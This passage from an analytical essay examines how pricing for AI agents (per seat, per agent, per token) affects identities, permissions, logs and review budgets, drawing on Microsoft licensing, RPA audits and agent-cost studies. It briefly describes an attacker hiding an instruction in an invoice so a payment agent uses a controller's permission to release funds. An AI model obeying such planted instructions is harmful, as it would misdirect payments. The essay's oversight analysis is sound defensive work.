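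Microsoft's records could support a better test. During the preview, customers had 25 licences to assign to agents and could not plan to buy more, because they had no price for them. If many customers stopped at exactly 25 agents and then added more after May 2026, when the limit no longer applied, the pattern would resemble the bunching in Ludlow's window counts. But customers joined the preview to experiment, so even a clear cluster might be weak evidence about firms that use agents daily.

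### Whose identity the agent uses

A Copilot seat affects whose identity agents use. It costs $30 per user per month, according to Microsoft's training material, and includes some use of agents that a firm builds with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Other use of those agents costs credits, at one cent each on pay-as-you-go terms.

According to a footnote in the licensing guide, Microsoft includes a run in the seat if the agent serves employees and operates "under the authenticated identity of a licensed Microsoft 365 Copilot User". A footnote to Microsoft's table of billing rates repeats this condition. The shorter answer in Microsoft's *FAQ for Copilot Studio billing and licensing* mentions only the user's licence, so a firm that relied on it could easily miss the identity requirement.

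The charge also depends on the type of agent. Copilot Studio offers three harnesses, and using the most capable one, the GitHub Copilot harness, always costs credits.

| How an employee-facing agent runs | Standard or Copilot Chat harness | GitHub Copilot harness |
|---|---|---|
| Under the identity of an employee with a Copilot seat | Included, within usage limits | Credits |
| For an employee without a Copilot seat | Credits | Credits |
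| By itself, when an event triggers it | Credits | Credits |

Two examples accompanying Microsoft's rates show the difference. In one, 150 employees question a sales agent. The 100 without Copilot seats use 48 credits each per day, for a daily total of 4,800 credits, or $48, and the 50 with seats add no charge. In the other, an agent starts by itself when an order arrives and takes four actions at five credits each, which costs 20 cents.

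Suppose the finance department's matching agent also takes four actions per invoice and handles 2,000 invoices a month. If it runs on its own, the bill is $400 a month. If a clerk with a Copilot seat starts the runs under their own identity, the runs add nothing to the bill until they reach usage limits, which Microsoft can change. A new $30 seat would pay for itself after 150 runs.

The rule therefore favours delegated access, which has a security benefit. An agent with the clerk's permissions can't fetch data the clerk isn't allowed to see, which avoids one form of the confused deputy problem. Someone also requested the run and may notice if the result looks wrong.

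But the agent's permissions now depend on who starts it. If the financial controller runs the matching agent, it may also be able to use the controller's permission to release payments, and an attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice telling it to do so. If the agent had its own access, the department could give it only the two permissions it needs.

The effect on logs depends on how the system records a delegated action. An entry that names both the clerk and the agent is more useful than one that names only the agent. If an entry names only the clerk, it is hard to tell whether the clerk or the software approved an invoice. People may also blame the clerk who pressed the button for a mistake caused by instructions that the agent's sponsor wrote.

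A separate identity also makes it easier to stop an agent. Microsoft advertises controls that use an agent's own identity to restrict it when it is risky, without removing the employee's access. If an agent can act only through an employee's account, blocking that account also stops the employee from working.

No published data shows how many firms choose delegated access because of the saving. Some would choose it anyway, because it lets them reuse permissions they have already set up. The incentive also applies only to agents that serve employees. The supplier agent answers people outside the firm, so the seat wouldn't cover its work, no matter whose identity it used.

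### Agentic work moves to a meter

During 2026 Microsoft stopped including much of its more autonomous AI in the per-user price. Copilot Cowork, which carries out long tasks using several tools, became generally available on June 16 with usage charges on top of the Copilot licence (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*). At that stage, Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* listed only Cowork and one programming interface under the new billing method.

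In September Microsoft extended the split. The seat still covers everyday work, such as summarizing a document, but Autopilot, Cowork and a coding tool called Code use credits. *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) describes Autopilot as an always-on agent. *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026) explains that the metered category can include unsupervised workflows and agents that run for hours. Users need a seat as well as credits for metered work.

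This removes the identity discount for the agents that probably need the most oversight. A Cowork task costs credits even when a licensed employee starts it under their own name, so delegated access no longer saves money. The same applies to agents built on the GitHub Copilot harness, such as Microsoft's example of an accounts payable agent that matches invoices to purchase orders. The finance department could still avoid the charge by building a simpler matching agent on the standard harness and having a clerk run it.

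The postponements apply only to new subscriptions to Copilot Business, a version for firms with up to 300 seats, bought through Microsoft's partners. Microsoft planned to turn on metered billing by default for these subscriptions from November 2, according to *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026). It then moved the date to December 1 and, on November 4, postponed it again to between January and March 2027. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft wanted to give partners more time to prepare.

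The delay changes a default setting, but firms must still pay for metered work, including Cowork. Small firms that leave metered billing off will have only the work that their seats cover, and the identity discount will continue for them.

When the default changes, each user will have a spending limit of 4,000 credits, or $40, per month. Partners can raise the limit or set it to zero. Microsoft classes a task that uses more than 700 credits as heavy, so an employee could run at most five heavy tasks before reaching the limit. In Microsoft's example, a firm with 100 users could spend up to 400,000 credits a month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*).

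An employee who has used up their allowance could get around a per-person limit by asking a colleague to run the next task. The task would then be recorded under the name of someone with no interest in the result. This is the reverse of multiplexing, because one person's work is spread over several accounts. Firms can reduce the temptation by giving a group a shared budget, which Microsoft's controls allow, or by making it easy to request more credits.

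Metering can help oversight by giving a firm a reason to track its agents. Microsoft lets administrators break down credit use by user, group, service or agent, so they could trace an unexpected bill to an agent that is running too often. But the bill doesn't show whether the agent should have done the work. In The Licensing Guide's *We Bought Copilot. What Are We Paying For Now?* (2026), licensing specialist Jukka Niiranen suggests testing whether anyone at a firm could tell if a doubling of its AI bill next month was good or bad news. He doubts that many organizations have a good answer.

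Prepaid credits can also run out. When a firm on prepaid Copilot Studio credits reaches 125% of its capacity, Microsoft lets current conversations finish, then disables the firm's custom agents until it has more capacity. If one of those agents checks changes to suppliers' bank details, the checks stop too, and the payment agent could keep paying suppliers without them unless it waits for the result.

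### One sponsor for thousands of agents

Charging per seat helps accountability because it gives the supplier a financial reason to connect each agent to a person. Under a per-agent licence, a firm could pay for an agent without anyone recording who used it or looked after it. Agent 365's terms at least make the firm ask who those people are.

They don't require it to choose a sponsor with enough time to check its agents. If a sponsor spent ten minutes a quarter checking each agent's permissions and recent activity, a thousand agents would take 167 hours a quarter, about a third of a full-time job. Three thousand would take 500 hours, the whole of a full-time job, leaving no time to investigate anything that looked wrong.

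Some sponsors may reach such numbers without deciding to. If five people with 400 agents each left the same team, Microsoft's automatic transfer would make their manager the sponsor of all 2,000. The register would still list a responsible person for every agent, but the manager might not know what most of the agents did.

The licence price is unlikely to be the main cause. Dividing 3,000 agents among 30 sponsors instead of one would add $435 a month, at $15 per additional sponsor, if the other 29 people already had the required products. The 500 hours of checking would cost $50,000 a quarter at $100 an hour, however many people shared the work. A firm that gives all the agents to one sponsor saves money mostly by not doing the checks.

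Microsoft could limit each licence to, for example, 50 agents. That would make neglect harder to hide, but it would also bring back a charge that depends on the number of agents. A sponsor with 50 agents would have a reason to merge two before adding another, even if the merged agent needed permissions that were safer kept separate. A firm can avoid creating that incentive by setting its own limit according to risk, with fewer agents per sponsor when the agents can move money or read email from strangers.

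## Charging per agent

Charging per agent rewards merging agents more directly than any other billing unit does, because a firm that turns two agents into one stops paying for the second. But contracts differ in how they define an agent, and some definitions instead reward sharing accounts or running agents at different times. Contract terms and price lists show these incentives, but the evidence of what customers did comes mostly from robotic process automation, an older kind of office software.

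### What the contract counts

On its busy morning, the finance department had three agent definitions, six agent identities and twelve agent instances. The cheapest way to cut the bill depends on which of these the supplier charges for.

| Supplier charges for | Units | Cheapest way to pay less | Likely effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 3 | Merge the three jobs | One agent gets all six permissions |
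| Identities | 6 | Put several agents on one account | Logs can't tell them apart, and the account needs all their permissions |
| Instances running at once | 12 | Run fewer at a time | Work finishes later, including checks |
| Hours of running time | Varies | Shorten or group the runs | Checks may become shorter or less frequent |

A charge per definition gives the strongest incentive to change how agents are designed. The merged agent could still run as twelve instances, so the department would pay for one definition instead of three without slowing anything down. Under a charge per running instance, the same merger saves nothing, because twelve instances cost the same whether they run one agent or three.

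The charge per identity is probably the worst for oversight, because sharing an account is so much easier than rebuilding the agents.

### Software robots

Robotic process automation is the nearest precedent for a per-agent charge, because firms have paid for it by the robot for years. The robots are software that imitates what a person does on a screen, such as signing into an application, copying figures and filling in a form. They follow fixed rules, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps.

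The *Licensing Models Policy* (2019) of UiPath, one of the main vendors, distinguishes attended from unattended robots. An attended robot is started by a person who is supposed to supervise it, while an unattended robot works without supervision. UiPath licensed attended robots by the person, counting either named users or the number of people using them at once. It licensed unattended robots by the largest number that could run at the same time.

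The policy forbade customers to run unsupervised work on an attended licence, but let them use an unattended licence for supervised work. UiPath was therefore charging separately for unsupervised work. The rule must have been hard to enforce, since a clerk could start a robot and then leave it unsupervised.

Blue Prism, a competitor, also counted simultaneous runs. In *Number of Licenses required*, a thread on its forum, a customer called Daniel_JebarajJ asked whether three processes on three machines needed separate licences. A Blue Prism employee replied that a licence limits how many processes can run at once, not how many processes or machines the customer has. Charles Trott, another forum contributor, wrote that licence keys had separate settings to limit simultaneous sessions, published processes and connected machines.

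Under these terms, a firm could keep its jobs in separate processes and still pay for only one robot, as long as the jobs ran one at a time. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, counts robots more strictly. A customer needs a licence record before creating any robots, and ServiceNow locks the customer's system, or the relevant part of it, if there are more robots than licences. Even an idle robot uses up a licence, so the customer has a reason to delete it or give its job to another robot.

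### Fitting the work onto fewer robots

Suppose each robot works an eight-hour day and the firm has jobs of five, four and three hours. Two robots are enough, because one can do the five-hour and three-hour jobs while the other does the four-hour job. A new four-hour job would also fit on the second robot at no extra licence cost. Both robots would then be full, so even a ten-minute job would need a third licence.

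Blue Prism costs £5,520 to £11,592 per licence per year on the UK government's Digital Marketplace. If each licence covers one session, a firm saves £11,040 to £23,184 a year by running three jobs in turn on one robot instead of all at once on three.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem bin packing, after the task of fitting packages into as few boxes as possible. Séguin, Tremblay and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Minimizing the number of robots required for a Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, using data from a North American bank with 12 types of financial transaction that had different market hours and deadlines. The bank needs enough licences to cover its busiest period, so their method searches for the timetable with the lowest peak. In tests on 39,000 artificial cases based on the bank's data, it found the best timetable within a minute about 94% of the time.

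The model limits when each type of transaction can run and how much time each robot has, but any robot can handle any type. A timetable that minimizes licences could therefore give one robot both halves of a task that separation of duties is meant to split. This would be a problem if the firm gave the robot one account for everything, but it need not be if each process signs in with its own account, because the robot then has only one job's permissions at a time.

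Deadlines make the packing much harder. In *Parameterized Complexity of Scheduling Problems in Robotic Process Automation*, Dvořák, Novák and colleagues (2026) consider work that arrives in several queues, each of which a robot must process in order. They prove that scheduling one robot is manageable if every item has the same time allowance. With two different allowances, the time needed to find an exact answer can grow very steeply with the number of queues. A finance department would have two allowances if it wanted changes to bank details checked within an hour and ordinary invoices processed within a day.

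There is little direct evidence of what customers did. In an anonymous forum post, *Need an explanation of Blue Prism Liecensing?*, a customer set out a timetable for ten processes on five machines. No more than four processes run at once, which matches the four sessions in the customer's example licence. This shows that at least one customer thought of the licence as a limit on how many processes could run at the same time, but the timetable may never have been used.

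Other customers seem to have left capacity idle. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises on software contracts, reports that robots used 40–65% of their licensed capacity in the 12 to 18 UiPath agreements it reviewed. The sample is small and the consultancy has a commercial interest in finding waste, but the figure is still plausible for firms that are busiest at the end of the month and buy enough robots to cover it.

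### Shared accounts and missing logs

Robots often had poor account controls, according to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. Its guidance, *The Risky Business of Bots*, describes generic usernames, shared passwords and unnecessarily high levels of access as the most common pitfalls, but gives no figures. Purdue University's *RPA Guidelines* require a separate account for each robot and an inventory of all robot accounts.

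Merging also caused problems. Struthers-Kennedy and Poulikakos write in *Building Bot Boundaries* that companies frequently combined several activities into one automated process for efficiency, then discovered that they had weakened a financial control. In their example, one person should start a transaction and another should review it. If the reviewer can also trigger the robot that starts transactions, one person controls both steps. They work for Protiviti, a consultancy that sells audit services, and they don't say whether licence fees contributed to the mergers.

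HUD Office of Inspector General's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) describes an attended robot at the US housing department that signed into a database with a machine's ID instead of the employee's. Investigators could not readily tell from the database which employee had made a search, and employees could have seen records they weren't authorized to see. The department's system could store all robot activity in central logs but wasn't doing so, and the officials and the contractor running it didn't know.

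The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages US government property and purchasing, had 119 active software robots in December 2022. It required the employees who ran them to review their logs every week but never gave those employees access to the logs, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). The auditors also examined the security plans for 16 systems that robots used. Seven plans didn't mention robots, and ten failed to list and authorize the robots' accounts.

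In February 2023, GSA responded to some of these problems by dropping its requirements for weekly log reviews and an annual review of each robot. GSA said its changes kept the robots secure, but it agreed to restore a requirement that security plans cover them.

None of these sources attributes account sharing to the price of a licence. Sharing an account wouldn't have saved any money on unattended robots licensed on terms like UiPath's or Blue Prism's, because the charge depended on how many robots ran at once. According to the *Digital Worker Identity Playbook*, a US government guide, some agencies put robots on group or system accounts because the teams setting them up could not assign them individual user accounts, or weren't authorized to. A charge per agent identity would give firms a financial reason to share accounts, which some organizations already did for convenience.

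### From robots to consumption

Vendors later moved away from a fixed charge per robot. In 2021, SecurityInformed reported that Blue Prism had introduced "burst" pricing for its cloud service, which let customers pay for extra use during a busy period instead of buying licences they would need for only a few days. This weakened the incentive to delay work until a robot was free.

UiPath had several separate units, including one for robots and another for AI agents. It then introduced "Unified Pricing" for its Maestro Orchestrate product, with a single consumption unit called the Platform Unit (*May 2025*, 2025). UiPath says customers can move these units between services if their plans change. Robots that UiPath hosts can also run on consumption units without a separate runtime licence, according to the research firm AIMultiple. For unattended robots on a customer's own machines, UiPath still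 sells runtimes, each of which allows one automation at a time.

UiPath charges for its AI agents by usage instead of extending its per-robot charge to them. The forum guide *Understanding UiPath Agent Licensing* explains that business customers pay for agent runs in Platform Units or Agent Units. A customer that splits an agent in two therefore pays more only if the two together use more units than the original did.

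### Who charges per agent in 2026

Few suppliers of AI agents seem to charge per agent. Gupta's survey of AI products had no category for it, and Microsoft dropped the per-agent licence it used in the Agent 365 preview. Oracle's charge for custom agents is the clearest current example, although its price also depends on the number of authorized users.

The idea survives in products that vendors present as staff. Blue Prism calls its robots digital workers, and some newer companies sell AI agents as digital employees. A Blue Prism licence works out at £460 to £966 a month, far above the roughly $49 at which merging existing agents broke even in the earlier example. But a digital worker that can run only one process at a time is usefully like a real employee, because extra jobs have to wait. An AI agent sold at a flat monthly fee might have no such limit. If the contract allowed any number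 of copies, the buyer could keep adding jobs to one digital employee without delay, and each job would bring more permissions.

Microsoft charges by the hour for the virtual desktops in Windows 365 for Agents, which are called Cloud PCs. Licensing School's *Windows 365 for Agents* dates the US preview to May 1, 2026, and general availability to June. The hourly rate is $0.40 in the US, and Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* lists prices of up to $0.80 in other regions, with the highest in South America.

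The charge depends on how long agents spend on tasks, not directly on how many agents there are. Microsoft adds up this time in each hourly window and rounds the total up to a full hour. If the total covers all the customer's machines, as the wording suggests, two agents that each work for ten minutes in the same hour cost 40 cents in total, the same as one agent that does both jobs in twenty minutes.

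Rounding does affect when agents run. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes of every hour, day and night, checking for suspicious changes to suppliers' bank details. If no other agent is using a Cloud PC, the department pays for 24 hours a day, or $9.60. Doing the same four hours of work in one overnight batch would cost $1.60, but a change made in the morning could go unnoticed until after that day's payments.

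For agents that need a desktop immediately, Microsoft also charges $5 a month for each Cloud PC that it keeps ready. Microsoft says agents take a machine from a shared pool and return it when they finish. A firm with twelve agents that never need more than three machines at once would pay $15 a month on top of the hourly charges, compared with $60 if each agent had its own machine. The agents can share machines and still keep separate identities.

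### The fee as a register

A per-agent fee could improve oversight by forcing a firm to keep a list of its agents. Someone has to approve each new charge. Unlike a seat price, the fee also shows what each agent costs, so a manager who sees $180 a year for an unused agent will probably ask why the firm still has it.

The housing department's technology office reported 14 robots in use, but inspectors found only seven. Two of the others had never gone into use, and the offices that ordered them had abandoned them without the technology office knowing. Three more were finished but not yet in use, and two were parts of a process that its users counted as one robot.

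The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) found that the department didn't track the costs of individual robots, including software licences, even though it paid licence fees. A charge for simultaneous runs wouldn't have produced a complete list of robots, because one licence can serve many robots that take turns.

A fee also doesn't automatically give each robot a budget holder. At the US tax agency, the IRS, a contractor charged $376,450 to develop and deploy a robot that checked whether companies were fit to receive government contracts. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit by the Treasury's inspector for tax (TIGTA), found that the money came from the technology department's general budget. The automation programme generally didn't assign its full costs to individual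 projects. The IRS agreed to give each project its own accounting code. That would do more to create a budget holder than a vendor's invoice sent to a central office.

Firms can also keep paying for licences that nobody uses. In the agreements that Redress Compliance reviewed, these "orphaned" licences made up 10–20% of the value of renewals. This is weak evidence, for the reasons given above, but it suggests that many customers don't check each licence before renewing.

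Cancelling a licence doesn't necessarily make an abandoned agent safe, either. The GSA Office of Inspector General found that 55 of the 56 employees assigned to 24 retired robots kept their access for more than 14 days after the robots were retired, the limit that the auditors took from GSA's policy. Seven kept access for almost ten months to a robot that handled personal information such as social security numbers. GSA replied that the policy set a deadline only for notifying account managers, but accepted that it needed to improve. A fee gives a firm a reason to stop paying for an agent, but not to remove its associated permissions.

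The biggest weakness of a per-agent fee is that it gives teams a reason not to register their agents. A team with 20 agents would pay $3,600 a year at $15 per agent per month if it registered them all, and nothing if it ran them on a system the vendor doesn't control. Teams with small budgets would have the strongest reason to avoid registering, and security staff may already know little about what those teams build. ServiceNow can lock its own system when a customer has too many robots, but it can't stop the customer from building them elsewhere.

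Microsoft avoids this problem by offering its cloud customers free registration. The same subscriptions include tools to find AI software on employees' computers and block unapproved agents there. Those tools matter because registering an agent is a chore, so a team may not do it even when it's free.

A firm could then discourage abandoned agents without charging for active ones, for example by disabling an agent's credentials after 90 days unless the sponsor renewed them. Unlike cancelling a licence, this would also cut off the agent's access. It would work less well for a sponsor with 2,000 agents, who would be tempted to renew them all at once.

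## Charging per token

A firm that pays per token pays for what its agents read and write, however many agents it runs. Splitting one agent's work among several can lower the bill if they reread less text, or raise it if they repeat each other's work. Researchers have measured the token use of single agents and teams in controlled experiments, so the evidence on costs is better than it is for per-seat or per-agent pricing. But the experiments used benchmark tasks and don't show which designs firms chose.

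### Rereading the history

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step the agent's software usually sends it the starting prompt again, followed by everything that has happened so far. The coding agents in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* worked this way.

If the starting prompt has b tokens and each call adds g tokens of new text, the first call reads b tokens, the second b + g and the third b + 2g. Over k calls, the agent reads:

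kb + gk(k − 1)/2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so long jobs become expensive quickly.

For example, a month-end reconciliation might need 40 calls. An agent's first call reads b = 5,000 tokens, and each later call reads g = 2,000 more than the one before. One agent making all 40 calls reads 1.76 million tokens. Four agents making ten calls each read 140,000 tokens apiece, or 560,000 in total. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, splitting the work cuts the input cost from $14.08 to $4.48.

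This assumes that the job divides into independent parts, as reconciling four bank accounts might. Tracing one missing payment through four systems probably wouldn't, because each agent would need a summary of what the others had found, or extra calls to find it again.

The saving comes from starting each part with a short history. Four agent instances that share one definition and one account save as much as four agents with separate accounts, so token prices give a firm no reason to prefer shared or separate identities.

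Token prices slightly encourage least privilege, or giving an agent only the tools it needs, because each tool's description counts as input on every call. An older Anthropic price page listed the company's text editing tool at 700 tokens for Claude 4 models. An agent that had this tool but never edited files would waste 28,000 tokens on the description over 40 calls, which cost about 8 cents on Sonnet 4.5.

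### What caching changes

Nearly everything a long-running agent reads qualifies for the prompt caching discount. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the full price. The 40-call agent pays full price for 83,000 tokens (the starting prompt and each later addition) and a tenth for the other 1,677,000. Excluding output and the fee for writing to the cache, it costs as much as 250,700 full-price tokens. The four shorter agents together cost as much as 138,800.

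Splitting the work among four agents still looks worthwhile with caching, but repeated work can cancel the saving. If each agent needs 16 calls instead of ten, the four together cost 254,000. Without caching, they would read 1.28 million tokens, still fewer than the single agent's 1.76 million.

In 2025, Anthropic's standard rate for cached text was a tenth of the full price. Google still charges that rate for one of its Flash models, plus an hourly storage fee. The newest large models have steeper discounts. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra at 5% of the full price, and Anthropic charges 2.5% for Fable 5.2. The table gives each cost in full-price input tokens.

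| Price of cached text | One agent, 40 calls | Four agents, 10 calls each | Calls per agent at which the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price (no caching) | 1,760,000 | 560,000 | 20 |
| 10% | 250,700 | 138,800 | 16 |
| 5% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 166,850 | 115,400 | 14 |
| 2.5% (Fable 5.2) | 124,925 | 103,700 | 13 |

On Fable 5.2 the split now saves 17 cents instead of $9.60, and three extra calls per agent wipe that out.

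A bigger discount on cached text could make one agent cheaper than four. The four agents use 92,000 full-price tokens and the single agent uses 83,000, because each of the four has its own starting prompt. If cached text cost less than about 0.7% of the full price, one agent would be cheaper even if splitting the work added no calls.

Agents with identical starting prompts can avoid most of this penalty by sharing a cached copy, which would save another 12 cents on Fable 5.2. But the prompt includes the list of tools, so the supplier agent's and the payment agent's prompts would both have to list the payment tool. The firm would then depend on separate accounts to stop the supplier agent from using it.

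Caches also expire, which makes waiting for a person more expensive. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. By its fortieth call, the agent in the example must reread 81,000 tokens, which on Fable 5.2 costs less than 2 cents from the cache and 65 cents without it. If a payment agent with a five-minute cache waits ten minutes for the controller's approval, its next step could cost an extra 63 cents. OpenAI sells 12-hour storage for GPT-6.2 Astra at 2.5 times the input price. A firm could also have the agent write a short summary before the pause and start a new instance from it afterwards.

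Some providers charge extra for a long history even if the agent never pauses. OpenAI has listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens for short contexts and $20 for long ones. Anthropic's older terms for Sonnet 4 and 4.5 doubled the price of every input token in a request with more than 200,000 of them, so one token over the limit raised the input cost of that call from 60 cents to $1.20. This jump is a notch like those in the window tax. The agent in the example would cross the limit on its 99th call, unless the firm split the job or cleared the history first.

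### Measured use by single agents

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* measures how much token use varies between runs, though it doesn't compare single agents with teams. The researchers gave 500 real software problems to agents built on eight models, with four runs per problem. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Variation that large could easily hide the 17% that the split saves on Fable 5.2.

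Spending more did not reliably improve the work. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. The researchers also examined Sonnet 4.5's bills and found that rereading cached text was the largest cost in every phase of the work, despite its low price per token.

The agents also inspected each problem and estimated its token use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use was never higher than 0.39, and every model's estimates were too low. Estimating cost less than 6% as much as the task itself for GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much as the task for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. A finance department could use such estimates to flag unusually expensive jobs, but not to set a tight budget.

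### Comparing single agents with teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software engineering. In the last column of the table, successes per token are scaled so that the single agent scores 100.

| Design | Tasks solved | Successes per token |
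|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 100 |
| Independent agents whose answers are combined | 37.0% | 63 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 35 |
| Lead agent with subagents | 46.3% | 32 |
| Lead agent with subagents that also message each other | 45.2% | 20 |

A lead agent with subagents solved about as many tasks as a single agent but used roughly three times as many tokens per success. The paper is better evidence that the subagent design uses more tokens per success than it is for the exact multiple. It reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent, or about 15 tokens per solved task, which is implausibly few, so the unit is probably a million tokens. It also reports equal reasoning budgets for all the designs, which is hard to reconcile with a threefold difference unless the count includes other tokens.

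The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, a lead agent with subagents raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the last, the same design lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A firm might reasonably pay three times as much for work like the financial analysis.

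An older multiple is harder to use because Kim and colleagues don't give its baseline. They cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system for the figure that agents consume 15 times more tokens. If the baseline is an ordinary chat, the figure would be little help in deciding whether to split one agent into several.

Later studies mostly favour single agents over teams when both have the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts. With the same budget of reasoning tokens, the single agent did as well as the teams or better, unless something impaired its use of the text in its context. This exception matters for very long jobs, where a model may overlook something it read much earlier.

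Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations, which resemble the supplier agent's work more closely. They compared a single agent with a three-agent team made up of a lead that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and a policy advisor. The team could write up to about four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation needed. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid pairings of model and industry and tied in the other. In the pairings with price data, the team cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much.

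The budget was not the only reason. In three pairings where theory favoured a team or was neutral, Yang and Shi removed the limit, and the team at best tied. But they report a serious flaw in their design. The lead planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of its instructions to change records. A better-built team might have done much better. The study also used small models, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not apply to a lead agent like Fable 5.2.

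Adding agents can also reduce the average number of tokens each agent uses while increasing the total, which is what the firm pays for. In the web development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents. Beyond that, both the average and the total rose.

### Cheaper models for subagents

An agent that combines several jobs normally needs a model good enough for the hardest one. Splitting the agent lets the firm give the easy jobs to a cheaper model, which can save far more than a shorter history does. OpenAI has listed its small model, GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents per million input tokens, an eightieth of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra.

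In the reconciliation example, input costs $1.33 with one Astra agent and a total of 92 cents with four. Replacing three of the four with Luna agents lowers the total to about 24 cents. The caching discount applies to both models, so it has little effect on the incentive to use the cheaper one.

The saving depends on whether the cheap model can do the work. In what they call a preliminary investigation, Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed strong and cheap models on a web research benchmark. Those with a lead agent did 12.6 percentage points worse, on average, than similar teams made up only of strong models. Strong subagents also mattered more than a strong lead, so a cheap lead with expensive subagents may work better than the reverse.

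On price alone, the finance department would choose a small model for the supplier agent, which handles a lot of routine email. But that agent also reads messages from strangers, and a weaker model might be easier to fool. Safety results differed greatly between models in the sepsis experiments, so the department would need to retest the whole team of agents after changing even one subagent's model.

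### Falling prices and longer jobs

Lower token prices weaken all these incentives for a fixed job. On Claude Opus 4.1, which cost $15 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached text, splitting the reconciliation saved $1.68. On Fable 5.2, it saves a tenth as much. At 2,000 jobs a month, the saving has fallen from about $3,360 to about $340, enough for three or four hours of staff time at $100 an hour.

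OpenAI says in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* that it aims to deliver more work at a lower cost with each generation. But Google plans to double the input price of the Flash model mentioned above, from 75 cents to $1.50 per million tokens, on January 1, 2027.

Cheaper tokens may also encourage firms to give agents longer jobs. If the reconciliation grows from 40 calls to 80, a four-way split on Fable 5.2 saves 89 cents instead of 17. This roughly fivefold increase in the saving could easily outweigh the effect of lower token prices.

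### Paying for a second look

Firms often use another model to review an agent's work or watch for suspicious behaviour. They pay for the tokens that model reads and writes too, so oversight and the work itself draw on the same budget. Any fee for storing logs is extra.

Caching has sharpened this competition. A reviewer that reads the 40-call agent's finished record is processing the text for the first time, so all 83,000 tokens are charged at full price, which comes to 66 cents on Fable 5.2. This would add less than 5% to the agent's input cost without caching, but it adds 66% with caching, because the agent's own input then costs only $1. The review now looks like an obvious place to save money, even though its cost hasn't changed.

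Splitting the agent doesn't help, because the reviewer would have to read four records totaling 92,000 tokens. Using GPT-6 Luna would cut the review's cost to less than a cent, but a small model might miss what a larger one would catch.

OpenAI also charges less for reviews that can wait. Background requests on GPT-6.2 Astra are 30% cheaper with a two-hour completion window and 40% cheaper with an eight-hour window. An overnight review could still stop Thursday's payment run, but it would be too late for a payment that goes out in ten minutes.

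A fixed budget can reduce reviews without anyone deciding to drop them. Suppose the department has $1,000 a month for input tokens, enough for a Fable 5.2 agent to do 600 reconciliations and for a second one to review them all. The department funds the reconciliations first, because suppliers complain when it pays late but nobody outside it notices a missing review. If the workload rises to 800 jobs, the reconciliations cost about $800, which leaves enough to review 38% of them, and at 1,000 jobs nothing is left for reviews.

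The studies of token use offer indirect evidence that this could happen. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, testing and verification took up 16.6% of Sonnet 4.5's rounds, mostly after the agent had explored the problem and written a fix. An agent that ran out of tokens partway through would therefore tend to stop before testing its fix.

Yang and Shi gave each team a hard token limit. When a team's budget ran low, their software let the lead write only to the customer, which ruled out further database lookups. About a third of the team conversations in the 13 valid pairings ran out of tokens, and no more than 39% of those succeeded in any pairing.

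Consulting the policy advisor was optional in that study. GPT-5-mini's team did so in 7 of 150 retail conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash's did so in all 150. Both teams had token limits, so a limit alone can't explain why GPT-5-mini's team rarely consulted it. The Gemini team also ran out of tokens more often, in 94 conversations compared with 51, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to the advisor. A firm that wants a check on every payment should require it in software rather than leave the choice to the agent.

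Judging agents by their successes per token can also discourage checking. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the lead agent checked its subagents' work, while nobody checked the independent agents. The unchecked teams had twice as many successes per token but failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 54% for the checked teams. A manager who looked only at token efficiency would choose the unchecked team, even though in finance one wrong payment could cost more than all the tokens saved.

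Separate budgets could make the problem worse. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues from theory that each party in a system of many agents spends too little on defences, because the defences also benefit others. If the supplier team pays to check changes to bank details, for example, much of the benefit goes to the team that sends the payments. A simple remedy is for the firm to fund checks from a central budget that the working agents can't spend. Yang and Shi's software did something similar on a small scale by holding back enough tokens for the team to finish its conversation with the customer.

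### Tokens the buyer can't see

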